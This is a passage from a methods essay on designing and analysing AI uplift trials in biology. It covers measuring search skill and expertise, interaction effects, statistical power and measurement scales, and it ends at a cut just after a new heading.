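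Now suppose a new model makes far fewer errors. Novices are no better at checking, but they have fewer mistakes to catch, so their chance of getting through the checking step rises to 0.9. Their chance of completing the task rises to 0.50, a gain of 41 percentage points over the internet alone. Experts would gain only 29 points even if the new model meant they always got through the checking step. The interaction effect has changed sign, from favouring experts to favouring novices, although the people and the task are the same. Novices with AI are still less likely to complete the task than experts without it (0.50 compared with 0.57).

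As AI improves, it can also go from narrowing the gap between workers to widening it. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models a job with two tasks, where output is the square root of the product of a worker's skills at each. Workers hand a task to AI only if it does the task better than they would. If a weaker worker has skills of 1 and 2 and a stronger one has skills of 3 and 6, their outputs differ by 2.8. If AI performs the first task at level 3, only the weaker worker benefits, and the gap narrows to 1.8. If AI performs it at level 12, both workers use it, but the stronger worker gains more because of their higher skill at the second task, and the gap widens to 3.6.

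The model leaves out over-trust and under-use, because its workers always know whether AI is better than they are. But it shows that who gains most can depend on which steps a new AI model improves. If AI gets better at the steps that hold novices back, they may start to gain more than experts. If it gets much better at one step and leaves another to people, those who are good at the remaining step may gain most. Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* that workers can put the time they save into the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. Novices who spend less time finding information could therefore check it more carefully, if they choose to use the time that way.

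The direction of an interaction effect, and not just its size, can therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

### AI tools that do the searching

Participants in OpenAI's 2024 study had to do any web searching themselves. Deep research tools, which companies began to release in late 2024, do much of this work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how these tools write search queries, read the results, look for gaps and produce a long report with citations.

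AI tools that search the web should make search skill matter less in the AI arm, because good and poor searchers who ask the same question benefit from the same searches. Search skill still matters just as much in the internet-only arm. The difference between the arms in how strongly search skill affects performance should therefore grow, and so should the extra uplift for poor searchers.

Users still have to ask for the right thing and judge the results. Tests cited in the same paper found that the linked page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would contain 11 unsupported claims if Deep Research wrote it and 3 if Claude did. A report's overall quality does little to help readers spot them. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a report can score well overall even when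 readers can't verify individual citations.

Deep research tools cite pages, and opening a cited page takes much less search skill than finding it. But deciding whether a technical paper supports a claim takes knowledge of the subject, so these tools may help bad searchers who know some biology more than bad searchers who know none.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether AI helps novices or experts more. Zhang and colleagues let novices use Gemini Deep Research once an hour, but the novices also had several other models, so the results can't isolate its effect. A direct test would measure participants' search skill first, then randomly give some of them a model that can search the web and others the same model without web search.

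## Measuring participants' search skill and biology expertise

To find out whether AI replaces search skill or biology knowledge, researchers have to measure the two separately. The two traits often go together, since people with biology doctorates have spent years looking for papers. But some people have one without the other, such as a librarian who searches expertly but may know no biology. If the traits affect uplift in opposite directions, a single score for "experience" could miss both effects.

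### How subject experts and skilled searchers differ

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of how people and computers find documents, were separating search skill from subject knowledge long before chatbots. In *Web search behavior of Internet experts and newbies*, Hölscher and Strube (2000) first interviewed 12 experienced internet users and watched them search. They then ran an experiment with questions about the introduction of the euro. Their *Searching on the Web* (1999) describes its two-by-two design, which compared people with and without web experience who had either a lot of background knowledge or little. Participants needed both web experience and knowledge of economics to search successfully, and each was associated with different search strategies.

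*How Medical Expertise Influences Web Search Interaction* (2008) reports that medical experts search with different words and choose different sites than other people do. White, Dumais and Teevan (2009), in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, extended the comparison to finance, law and computer science, and built a model that predicts from people's searches whether they are experts. However, they counted anyone who had visited one of a few specialist websites as an expert, which is a rough test because a patient may also open a medical database.

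Search skill seems to matter most for finding the right website. In *Differences between novice and experienced users in searching information*, Lazonder, Biemans and Wopereis divided 25 school pupils into two groups by web experience and a proficiency test. The groups had similar knowledge of the subject. The experienced pupils found the right sites faster and more often, but were no better at finding information within a site. The sample was small and the web has changed a lot since, but if the result still holds, AI tools that provide links do the part of the work that skilled searchers did better.

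### Self-rated search skill

The simplest way to measure search skill is to ask people how good they are at searching. In *Factor Analysis of a Search Self-Efficacy Scale*, Brennan, Kelly and Zhang (2016) examined a 14-item questionnaire that they had used in their research for six years. Each item begins "How confident are you that you can", and people answer on a scale from 1 (totally unconfident) to 10 (very confident). The items cover skills such as turning a topic into correct search queries, using operators such as AND, OR and NOT, and finding articles "similar in quality to those obtained by a professional searcher". The score is the average of the 14 answers.

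Most people gave themselves similar scores. Across 327 responses from eight studies, the average was 7.47 and the standard deviation 1.36. The studies' averages ranged only from 7.1 to 7.8, although some studies recruited university students, others online crowdworkers and others members of the public. Brennan and colleagues concluded that the scale probably can't distinguish between people with different levels of search expertise, although these groups may really have been equally skilled. People rated themselves lower on advanced skills such as using search operators, so narrower questions might work better.

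Confidence is also a poor guide to search ability. Earlier research cited by Brennan and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how well they search. This isn't surprising, because someone who stops looking after finding a plausible wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong. Urgo, Arguello and Capra (2026) asked people how well they had planned and monitored their learning during a search, and found no correlation between these self-ratings and how much they had learned. However, that study was about learning rather than finding answers.

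Asking people how well they understand internet terms seems to measure their online skill better than asking them to rate that skill directly. Eszter Hargittai, who studies how people use the internet, developed a survey in which people rate their understanding of terms such as "advanced search", "PDF" and "cache" from 1 (none) to 5 (full). Their score is the average rating. In 2005 she compared survey answers with people's performance on online tasks and found that some sets of knowledge items predicted performance better than self-rated skill did. The items would be less useful in a biology study, though, because nearly everyone with a doctorate knows what a PDF is, and most of the experts would score close to the maximum.

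Researchers have long known about these problems. *Development and validation of the Internet Skills Scale (ISS)* lists self-reporting among the weaknesses of earlier measures, along with incomplete coverage and vague concepts. But researchers keep developing questionnaires because they are convenient. *An Exploratory Factor Analysis of the Online Information Literacy Self-Efficacy (OILS) Instrument* (Zakharov, Traynor and Maybee, August 2026) presents another one, which measures undergraduates' confidence in handling information for online courses.

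### Timed search tasks

A search test gives more direct evidence. Researchers set questions with known answers, limit the time, and record whether each person finds the answer and how long it takes. Lazonder and colleagues gave pupils three 13-minute assignments. They combined time and success into an efficiency score and counted the actions pupils needed to solve a task.

The scoring rule can change who counts as the better searcher. Suppose Anna finds six answers in 12 minutes and Ben finds eight in 24. Anna scores higher on answers per minute, but Ben finds more. The better rule depends on the trial. Hardly anyone ran out of time in OpenAI's 2024 study, so a search test for a study like that should probably reward correct answers more than speed.

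*Validated digital literacy measures for populations with low levels of internet experiences* (2023) describes observed tasks as objective but slow, costly and hard to use on a large scale. These are serious drawbacks for a national survey, but not for an uplift study. Participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 148 hours, so a 20-minute search test would have added very little to their time in the study.

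It is hard to measure search skill without also measuring subject knowledge. A biologist may already know the answer to a biology question, or know the technical term that leads straight to it. Researchers can reduce this problem by first asking each question without internet access and not counting those a participant can already answer. They can also choose questions whose answers can be found by searching with ordinary words.

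### Search logs

Search logs record the queries people type, how they change them and which pages they open. Researchers can collect logs from every participant without setting a test, but it's hard to tell from a log who is good at searching. Brennan and colleagues point out that some studies found expert searchers write longer queries than novices, while others contradicted this. Findings also conflict on how many queries experts submit, how many results they open and how quickly they search. One explanation is that good searchers adapt to the task, so they may open a single page for an easy question and 20 for a hard one.

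Counts of reformulations, meaning changes to an earlier query, can also misrepresent search skill. According to Boxes and Arrows' *Novices Orienteer, Experts Teleport*, novices change their queries often but only in trivial ways. Someone who swaps one word for a near-synonym six times will look more persistent by this measure than someone who realizes after one failure that the whole approach is wrong.

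Search logs also reflect both search skill and subject knowledge. The patent *Domain expertise determination* (Dumais, Teevan and White, 2012) describes how to estimate a person's expertise in a subject from their queries, the sites they visit and how they move between them. If these data reveal how much someone knows about a subject, a log of biology searches can't cleanly measure search skill. A biologist may look like a skilled searcher only because they know the correct technical terms.

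Logs are more useful as a supplement to a test, because they can show why someone failed. For example, a participant may never have found a good page, or may have opened one and missed the answer. In *Information Seeking on the World Wide Web*, Hölscher combined questionnaires that simulated single steps of a search with real search tasks, which he recorded with both a log and observers' notes.

### Degrees, specialties and knowledge tests

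Researchers know about participants' expertise mostly from their qualifications, which are easy to check but cover a wide range of people. OpenAI required its students to have taken at least one university course but set no upper limit, so the group could include both someone who had taken one course years ago and someone close to finishing a biology degree. This may help explain why the cohort was more experienced than OpenAI had expected.

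The label "PhD biologist" is just as broad. A plant ecologist and a virologist may both have doctorates and laboratory experience, but they would find very different questions easy. Counting years of experience doesn't capture this difference, and it gives a year spent managing a department the same weight as a year of laboratory work.

Specialty is more informative, but it depends on both the person and the task. An expert could have specialized in the subject of just one of OpenAI's five tasks. Researchers could therefore ask participants beforehand whether they have worked on anything similar to each task, describing the tasks in general terms so that nobody can prepare.

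A knowledge test measures what people currently know, regardless of their degree. It scores students and experts on the same scale, so a strong student can score above a biologist who has forgotten the basics or never needed them. The questions have to vary in difficulty to avoid ceiling and floor effects, and like any written questions, they don't measure practical skill.

### Active Site's experience score

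Active Site, the organisation that ran the 2025 laboratory trial, measured participants' practical experience with a score called BIO-EXP, which gives more detail than a label would. The score runs from 0 (least experience) to 30 (most) and is the sum of five subscores from 0 to 6, one for each of the trial's five laboratory tasks.

All 153 participants were novices, in that none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but their scores still varied widely. The average score was 4.4 in the internet-only arm and 5.0 in the AI arm, with standard deviations of 4.7 and 4.6. Because scores can't go below zero, standard deviations about as large as the averages mean that many participants must have scored near the bottom and a few much higher. The median scores were only 3 and 4.

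The participants were new to the laboratory, but they were not typical members of the public, and their backgrounds varied. Some had only finished high school, while seven had master's degrees. About half came from biological fields, a third from other sciences and technical subjects, and most of the rest from the humanities. They averaged about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning with a population average of 100.

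The BIO-EXP score suits a laboratory trial because it covers the skills that the trial tested. Its main weakness is that the total can hide what kind of experience someone has. A person with 5 points for pipetting and none for anything else gets the same total as someone with 1 point for each of the five skills. Pipetting, the most basic of these skills, supplied about half of the average total in both arms (2.3 of 4.4 points and 2.6 of 5.0), so differences in the total partly reflect how much people had pipetted. For a study with written tasks, a knowledge test would be more relevant than either the total or the subscores.

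### Why timing matters

Researchers need to measure a moderator before participants learn which arm they are in. If they measure it afterward, it is a post-treatment variable, like the page counts in OpenAI's logs. The arm may then affect the scores, so people with the same score in different arms may not be comparable.

An invented example shows how this can create a spurious interaction effect. Each arm has 40 diligent people, of whom 60% succeed at a task, and 40 casual people, of whom 20% succeed. AI doesn't change anyone's chance of success. In the internet-only arm, all the diligent people run many web searches and all the casual people run few. In the AI arm, half of the diligent people ask the model instead, so they also run few searches.

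| | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many searches | 40 diligent people, 60% succeed | 20 diligent people, 60% succeed | 0 points |
| Few searches | 40 casual people, 20% succeed | 40 casual and 20 diligent people, 33% succeed | 13 points |

AI helped nobody, but it seems to give people who search little an uplift of 13 points. This apparent uplift comes entirely from the diligent people who moved into the lower row. If the researchers had sorted people by a search test taken before randomisation, both rows would have shown no uplift.

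Active Site tested whether the number of YouTube searches participants made moderated the uplift from AI, and found no evidence that it did. But participants made those searches during the trial, and the AI arm ran fewer internet searches overall, so access to AI may have changed the count. The result therefore doesn't show whether people who are good at learning from videos gain more or less from AI.

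Active Site gave its reasoning test at the end, but this is probably a smaller problem because eight weeks with a chatbot are unlikely to change how well someone solves visual puzzles. The bigger concern is that only 127 of the 153 participants took the test. If AI affected who stayed until the end, those who remained in the two arms may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented.

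Participants completed even the trial's "baseline" surveys only at session 5, after randomisation and several days of laboratory work. By then many had passed the pipetting task, which took the median participant about two days in the AI arm and three in the internet-only arm. Someone who had just struggled with a pipette might describe her earlier experience more modestly than she would have a week before. However, the two arms had similar BIO-EXP scores, so there's no sign of a large distortion, and people's answers about past experience are less likely to change than their opinions.

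Between weeks 2 and 8 of the trial, people in the internet-only arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI arm became less convinced that it had. Trust in AI would therefore be a bad moderator if researchers measured it at the end of the trial.

Some measures, such as how much text participants exchanged with the models, exist only in the AI arm. These can't be moderators in the usual sense, because the internet-only arm has no corresponding heavy and light users to compare against. If heavy users do better, it may be because the model helped them or because more determined people send more messages.

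### Whether trials have scored search skill beforehand

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI's 2024 study nor the Active Site trial has published a search-skill score for its participants, from either before or after randomisation. Both logged what people did online, and Active Site also surveyed laboratory experience, experience with AI, attitudes to it and general confidence. But neither collected data that could distinguish good searchers from poor ones before AI could affect how they searched, so neither can show whether AI helps poor searchers most. These are only two trials, but they are among the best known in the field.

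### A baseline battery

A future trial could fill this gap by giving participants three tests, about an hour in total, before they learn which arm they are in. The sample questions below are invented and use harmless biology.

| Test | Sample question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Search test, with AI tools blocked | About how many times larger is an onion's genome than a human's? (About five) | Correct answers within the time limit |
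| Knowledge test, without the internet | What does an enzyme do to a reaction's activation energy? (Lowers it) | Correct answers |
| AI test, with the same model for everyone | Which of these ten answers from a model are wrong, and what should they be? | Right answers kept and wrong answers corrected |

The search test should include questions that are difficult in different ways. The onion question makes people find two figures and combine them. Another question might ask for the year researchers published the honeybee's genome (2006), which only requires finding the right page. A third might ask for an experiment that contradicts the popular belief that goldfish forget everything within seconds, which requires judging whether a source is good enough. Researchers would have to block the AI summaries in search engines, or the test would partly measure how good the summaries are.

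A test with only a few questions depends too much on luck. Psychologists describe this in terms of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If the answers to any two questions have a correlation of *r* on average, the reliability of a test with *n* questions is:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the average correlation between questions is 0.2, a test with eight questions has a reliability of 0.67 and one with 16 has a reliability of 0.80. Noisy scores make differences in uplift between groups harder to detect, so doubling the length of the test is worthwhile if participants have the patience for it. A small pilot would also help researchers find and replace questions that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong.

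The AI test's two counts measure over-trust and under-use separately. Catching errors also takes knowledge of biology, so researchers should analyse these counts together with the knowledge score. They could add a task in which participants prompt the model themselves, because someone who spots errors well may not be good at asking for what they need.

All participants should take the AI test, including those who will later have only the internet. Otherwise researchers couldn't compare skilled AI users in one arm with equally skilled users in the other. The test gives participants some practice, which might raise the uplift slightly, but trials often provide practice anyway. Active Site gave all its participants four hours of training in using AI models before assigning them to arms.

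Researchers could also use the scores when they randomise. Active Site split its participants by whether they preferred morning or afternoon sessions, only to ensure there was enough laboratory space, and then randomised within each group. A trial with a search test could do the same with good and poor searchers, so that the arms have similar numbers of each.

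## Testing for a difference between groups, and how pooled results can hide one

Once researchers have measured expertise and scored everyone's work, they can test whether the uplift differs between groups. They usually do this with a regression, an equation that predicts each person's score from their arm and their group:

score = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*E* + β₃*TE* + error

*T* is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for people in the internet-only arm. *E* is 1 for experts and 0 for novices, so the product *TE* is 1 only for experts with AI. The error is whatever else raises or lowers a person's score. Suppose again that novices average 30 without AI and 50 with it, while experts average 60 and 70:

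| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Novices' average score with the internet only | 30 |
| β₁ | Novices' uplift | 20 |
| β₂ | Experts' lead over novices with the internet only | 30 |
| β₃ | Experts' uplift minus novices' uplift | −10 |

The coefficient of the product term, β₃, is the interaction effect. It is negative here because novices gain more. Researchers test whether β₃ differs from zero to find out whether the uplift differs between the groups.

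β₁ is the uplift for whichever group is coded 0, though it is easily mistaken for the average uplift. If researchers code novices as −0.5 and experts as +0.5 instead, β₁ becomes the average of the two uplifts, 15 points, and β₃ stays at −10. A reader of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman, described a hospital study in which the researchers made this mistake. Leadership on safety was associated with more learning from incidents in small hospitals and had roughly no effect in large ones. The researchers nevertheless concluded that leadership mattered in general, and mattered more in small hospitals.

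### Why two separate tests are not enough

Many researchers skip the product term and test each group separately. If the uplift is significant for experts but not for students, they conclude that AI helps experts more. In *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006), Gelman and Hal Stern explain why this conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose one group gains 25 points and another gains 10, each with a standard error of 10. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. The gain of 25 is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant, and the gain of 10 is one standard error from zero, which is not. The gains differ by 15 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, because both estimates are uncertain. The difference is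 only about one standard error from zero, so it could easily be due to chance.

The problem remains even when p values fall far on either side of the arbitrary 0.05 threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), another post on Gelman's blog, compares a p value of 0.005, which most researchers consider very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. The two results are about 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

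Separate tests are even more misleading when the groups differ in size. Suppose AI raises everyone's score by 10 points and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 experts split evenly between the arms, the standard error is 4 and the uplift is significant. With 24 students, the standard error is about 8 and the same uplift is not significant, only because the sample is smaller.

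The mistake can also hide a real difference. If experts gain 15 points and students lose 15, each with a standard error of 10, neither result is significant, but the 30-point difference between them is.

Testing each arm separately can give a very different impression from testing the interaction. In Active Site's laboratory trial, reasoning test scores significantly predicted success at one task in the internet-only arm (p = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (p = 0.075), yet the interaction test showed no sign of a difference between the arms (p = 0.90).

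### How many people an interaction test needs

Interaction effects are harder to estimate than pooled effects because they combine four uncertain averages, each based on fewer people. Suppose a trial has *N* people, half experts and half novices, with each group split evenly between the arms. Scores in each of the four cells have a standard deviation of *s*. An average over *n* people has a variance of *s*²/*n*, and the variance of the difference between two averages is the sum of their variances.

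The pooled effect compares two arms of *N*/2 people, so its standard error is:

√(*s*²/(*N*/2) + *s*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*s*/√*N*

The interaction effect compares four cells of *N*/4 people, so its standard error is:

√(4 × *s*²/(*N*/4)) = 4*s*/√*N*

The interaction effect therefore has twice the standard error of the pooled effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a trial needs four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the pooled effect.

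Interactions are also often smaller than pooled effects. In the original post of the same title (2018), Gelman assumed that a typical interaction is half the size of the pooled effect. An interaction half as large, estimated with twice the standard error, is only a quarter as many standard errors from zero. A trial therefore needs 16 times as many people (4²) to have the same chance of detecting it.

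The factor of 16 depends on this assumption, which several of Gelman's readers questioned. If the interaction is a different size, the multiple is 4 × (pooled effect ÷ interaction effect)². In each row below, the pooled effect is 20 points:

| Uplift in one group | Uplift in the other | Interaction effect | People needed, compared with the pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times as many |
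| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The same number |

*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a similar calculation for trials that test two treatments at once. If the main effect is 0.3 standard deviations, researchers need 664 people to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* recommends sample sizes for 12 types of interaction, which differ partly in whether the effect shrinks, disappears or reverses in the second group.

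Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, this requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. A trial with 80% power for the pooled effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half that size. Interaction estimates that do reach significance would be more than three times the true size on average, because in a trial this small only an overestimate can be significant.

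Most human uplift studies are too small to test whether uplift differs between groups. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies in biology and other fields, and the median study had 110 participants. A study of that size, split evenly between experts and novices, would have 80% power only if the difference in uplift between the two groups were at least about 1.1 standard deviations. The Argentine business experiment had 1,174 participants, and the difference in uplift between its education groups was about 0.41 standard deviations, which would take about 750 people to detect with the same power.

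### The 0.63-point difference

The experts in OpenAI's 2024 study gained 0.63 points more accuracy than the students. For 80% power to detect a true difference of *d* points, a balanced trial needs:

*N* = (2.8 × 4*s* / *d*)²

The relevant *s* is the standard deviation of people's average accuracy over the five tasks. OpenAI doesn't report *s* in its article, but it offers the raw data for download. If *s* is 1.5, the trial needs (16.8 ÷ 0.63)², or about 710 people. With the 100 people OpenAI had, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the power about 18%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.8, so the data would be compatible with experts gaining much more than students or somewhat less.

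According to OpenAI's footnote, total accuracy would have been significant without a correction. This puts a rough upper limit on *s*, because significance in a one-sided test requires a difference of about 1.7 standard errors. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, *s* can't be much above 1.9. If it refers to the average gain across all participants, the limit is about 1.7. A trial might therefore need somewhat more than 710 people, perhaps as many as 1,100. If *s* were only 1.0, about 320 would be enough.

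These figures assume that the true difference is 0.63 points, but an estimate from 100 people is unreliable. Researchers planning a new trial would do better to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would change a decision. If that is 0.3 points and *s* is 1.5, they need more than 3,000 people. They would also have to give both groups the same model, which OpenAI didn't do.

Small studies can still be useful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study too small for significant results. The researchers argue that future work should focus less on significance and more on how uplift happens, for example by watching what people do with the model. Gelman similarly advises researchers to accept that their estimates of interactions will be very uncertain. A confidence interval from a small trial shows that uncertainty, whereas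 "no significant interaction" may sound like evidence that the groups are the same.

### Who is in the pooled effect

The pooled effect is a weighted average of the uplifts in each group. If *w* is the share of participants who are novices, then:

pooled effect = *w* × novices' uplift + (1 − *w*) × experts' uplift

If the uplift is 20 points for novices and 10 for experts, the pooled effect is 19 points when 90% of participants are novices and 11 when 10% are. Two teams with these different mixes of participants could test the same model on the same tasks, make no mistakes, and report results that differ by 8 points.

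The share of novices in a sample often depends on who was available. Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited people through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. One researcher they interviewed wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. A pooled effect from a sample like this applies to that mix of people, and the effect could be quite different for the people who matter to a decision about risk.

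Here are three invented trials with 200 people each:

| | One group | The other group | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 50 novices gain 20 points | 150 experts gain nothing | 5 |
| Cancellation | 100 novices gain 10 points | 100 experts lose 10 points | 0 |
| Small high-gain group | 10 people gain 40 points | 190 people gain 1 point | About 3 |

In the dilution example, pooling novices with experts hides a large effect on the novices. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 within each group, the pooled effect of 5 points has a standard error of 2.8 and isn't significant. The novices' gain of 20 points has a standard error of 5.7 and is highly significant, even though novices are only a quarter of the participants. Recruiting more experts would make the pooled estimate more precise but also move it closer to zero.

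Opposite effects in novices and experts are unlikely to cancel completely when results are pooled, but they could plausibly cancel in part. AI may help novices find information but lead some experts to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided. A pooled effect near zero would then look like evidence that the model makes no difference, even though it helps novices and harms some experts.

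The small high-gain group is the hardest to detect and may matter most for risk. With 10 such people in the trial, each arm gets about five. Their gains would raise the standard deviation of scores in the AI arm only from 20 to about 22, too little to notice. If researchers know in advance what distinguishes these people, they can recruit more of them. Otherwise, they can compare the highest scores in the two arms, as OpenAI did when it counted scores of 8 or more, but the comparison will be imprecise with only a handful of such people.

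Skill with language models could be one such trait. During its study of attack planning, RAND added a team with a lot of experience with these models, and Walsh reports that this team scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams. But this was a single team, its members were also good at interpreting academic papers, and RAND did not assign it at random. RAND thought that who was on a team probably explained more of the variation in scores than whether the team had a model.

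### Finding groups that don't exist

Researchers looking for hidden groups raise their chance of a false positive if they test every trait they have recorded, such as age, degree, specialty and chatbot use. If AI helps everyone equally, 10 independent interaction tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 20 tests have a 64% chance.

Researchers are most tempted to look for differences between groups when a study finds no overall effect. Gelman calls interactions an "escape valve" because researchers can nearly always find some group in which the treatment seems to have worked. One of his examples is a claim that men's arm size affects their political attitudes, which depended on taking their parents' socioeconomic status into account.

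Choosing how to divide people into groups has the same effect as running more tests. A researcher who can define "expert" as someone with a doctorate, five years of experience or a knowledge score above 70 has three chances to find a difference.

Researchers can correct for this by using a stricter threshold, but then they need more people. With a Bonferroni correction for ten interactions, the example above would need about 1,200 people instead of 710. A correction also makes it easier to miss a group that AI helps. A better solution is to choose one or two interactions before the trial and treat any other finding as an idea to test in the next trial.

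### Points, ratios and odds

As in the example of a task with three steps, the answer to "who gains more?" can depend on how researchers measure the gain. Suppose AI raises novices' chance of completing a task from 5% to 15% and experts' chance from 40% to 60%:

| Measure of gain | Novices | Experts | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 20 | Experts |
| Ratio of success rates | 3.0 | 1.5 | Novices |
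| Odds ratio | 3.4 | 2.3 | Novices |
| Reduction in failure rate | About a tenth | A third | Experts |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. Here AI multiplies experts' odds by 2.25 and novices' odds by 3.35, so the ratio of odds ratios is 2.25 ÷ 3.35, or 0.67. Logistic regression, the usual method for success-or-failure outcomes, works with odds, so its product term tests whether the ratio of odds ratios is 1, not whether the groups gain the same number of points.

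The distinction matters a lot when the groups have very different success rates without AI. If AI multiplied experts' odds by 3.35 as well, a logistic regression would show no interaction, but experts' success rate would rise by 29 percentage points, from 40% to 69%, while novices' would rise by only 10.

*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that if two factors both make an outcome more likely and their effects multiply, their combined effect is more than the sum of their separate effects. So in an uplift study where AI helps and experts start ahead, the interaction between AI and expertise can't be zero in both percentage points and ratios. If AI doubles everyone's success rate, experts gain more points, and if both groups gain the same number of points, novices improve by a larger ratio.

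The same thing happens with numerical scores. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 observations in which two factors affect the logarithm of an outcome without interacting. A regression on the logarithm correctly shows no significant interaction (p = 0.57), but a regression on the outcome itself shows one. Statisticians call an interaction removable if it disappears on another scale.

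*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) explains that if a treatment helps one group on average and harms another, no transformation of the scale can remove the interaction. A finding that AI helps novices and harms experts would therefore be much more robust than a finding that it helps both but novices more. The review also warns against removing an interaction by using a scale that nobody can interpret.

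For questions about risk, percentage points are usually the best measure because they show how many more people would succeed. If 1,000 people from each group attempted the task, AI would add 100 successful novices and 200 successful experts. If 10,000 novices and 1,000 experts attempted it, AI would add 1,000 successful novices and still only 200 successful experts. The ratios can't show this without the starting rates. For example, tripling a success rate from 1 in a million to 3 in a million adds only two successes per million people.

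Epidemiologists also use differences for some questions about interaction. Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity*, report a consensus that researchers should judge whether two exposures physically act together by checking whether their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers who have only ratios can still check for this difference. In the example, the success rate is 3 times as high for novices with AI as for internet-only novices, 8 times as high for internet-only experts and 12 times as high for experts with AI. The excess due to interaction is 12 − 3 − 8 + 1 = 2. Multiplying it by the starting rate of 5% gives 10 percentage points, which is how much more experts gain from AI than novices do.

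Ratios are more useful for applying a result to a different setting if there is reason to think that AI multiplies success rates by a similar amount there. Points on a marking scale, such as OpenAI's ten-point scale for accuracy, are harder to interpret than success rates, because a rise from 2 to 3 may matter much less than a rise from 8 to 9. Whatever scale they choose, researchers should publish the results for all four cells so that readers can calculate results on the other scales.

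### A trial that could answer the question

The trial would need similar numbers of experts and novices, and researchers would use stratified randomisation, randomising each group separately so that both split evenly between the arms. Equal group sizes matter because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. If 90% of participants are novices, the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people as a balanced one to estimate the interaction equally well. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggested stratifying by earlier experience with AI.

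Every group should use the same model, with the same safeguards, training and time limit, and take part during the same weeks. Companies sometimes change a model without announcing it, and one researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed had noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update. If novices took part in spring and experts in autumn, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

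Cheating can create a false difference in the same way, or hide part of a real one. Suppose novices gain 20 points from AI and experts gain 10. If a fifth of the internet-only novices use a chatbot and get the full benefit, the novices' measured uplift falls to 16 points. If no experts cheat, the interaction shrinks from 10 points to 6. Equal supervision would help, and so would letting participants admit to AI use after the study without losing their pay.

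Before the trial starts, researchers should register the interaction they plan to test, how they will measure expertise, and the outcome and scale they will use. If they leave out the scale, then with results like the success rates of 5%, 15%, 40% and 60% in the example, they could choose the scale that gives the answer they prefer.

#### Using scores instead of labels

If researchers have test scores for knowledge and search skill, they shouldn't split people into "high" and "low" groups at the median. For scores that follow a bell curve, this wastes about as much information as throwing away a third of the participants. It also treats someone just above the median as the equal of the best person in the trial. Researchers can put the scores directly into the regression:

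score = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*K* + β₃*S* + β₄*TK* + β₅*TS* + error

*K* is knowledge of biology and *S* is search skill, both measured before randomisation. The coefficient β₄ is the change in uplift per extra point of knowledge among people with equal search skill, and β₅ is the change per extra point of search skill among people with equal knowledge. The two could have opposite signs. The model assumes that uplift changes linearly with knowledge and search skill, so researchers should also check for a curve, which would appear if, for example, people with middling scores gain most.

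The two effects are hard to separate if the people who know the most biology are also the best searchers. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, estimating each interaction takes about 1.6 times as many people as it would if the scores were uncorrelated. Recruiting people who are strong in only biology or only searching would therefore help.

#### Borrowing information between groups

A trial with many levels of training will have few people at each level, so some of the separate estimates will be extreme by chance. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it furthest where the data are weakest. In a simple version:

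adjusted uplift = overall uplift + *k* × (group's uplift − overall uplift)

*k* = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true uplifts across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose the overall uplift is 15 points, τ is 5, and second-year students seem to gain 30 points. If the standard error is 10, *k* is 0.2 and the adjusted estimate is 18 points. If a larger sample cuts the standard error to 5, *k* is 0.5 and the adjusted estimate is 22.5 points.

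Partial pooling is a compromise between reporting only the average, which can hide real differences, and treating each group's result as accurate, which produces false differences. Active Site used it to combine results from its five laboratory tasks, and researchers could use the same method for groups of people. It works less well with only two groups, because two results are too few to estimate well how much uplift varies between groups.

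#### Testing the same people with and without AI

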